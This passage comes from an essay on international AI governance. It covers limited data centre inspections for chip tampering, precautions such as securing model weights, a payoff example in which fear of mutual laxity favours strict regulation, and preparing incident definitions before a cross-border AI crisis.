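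Limiting what inspectors see can also protect secrets. Belfield suggests that they visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. They wouldn't need to see a developer's weights or algorithms.

Some precautions help a country even if its rival cheats, so they don't depend on trust. Two examples are protecting model weights from theft and monitoring agents for break-ins. Governments can require both now and leave the harder questions for later. Schwab and colleagues likewise argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to forbid.

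Fear may also partly substitute for trust. In the example with exclusion, suppose both governments come to believe that mutual laxity is so dangerous that it is worth only 0.5 to each of them, instead of 2. A strict state facing a lax one still gets 1, so strictness is now the better choice whatever the other state does. But both governments have to believe in the danger, and it might take a disaster to convince them.

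According to a Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues, meaningful global coordination will come only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only if institutions already exist to build on. That may be too pessimistic, since the US and China agreed on an incident channel without such a crisis. But the prediction is a good reason to prepare. Britain, Japan and the EU could agree on common definitions of an incident and practise inspections on data centres in their own territory. If a crisis then led the US and China to negotiate, they could start with methods that others had already tried.
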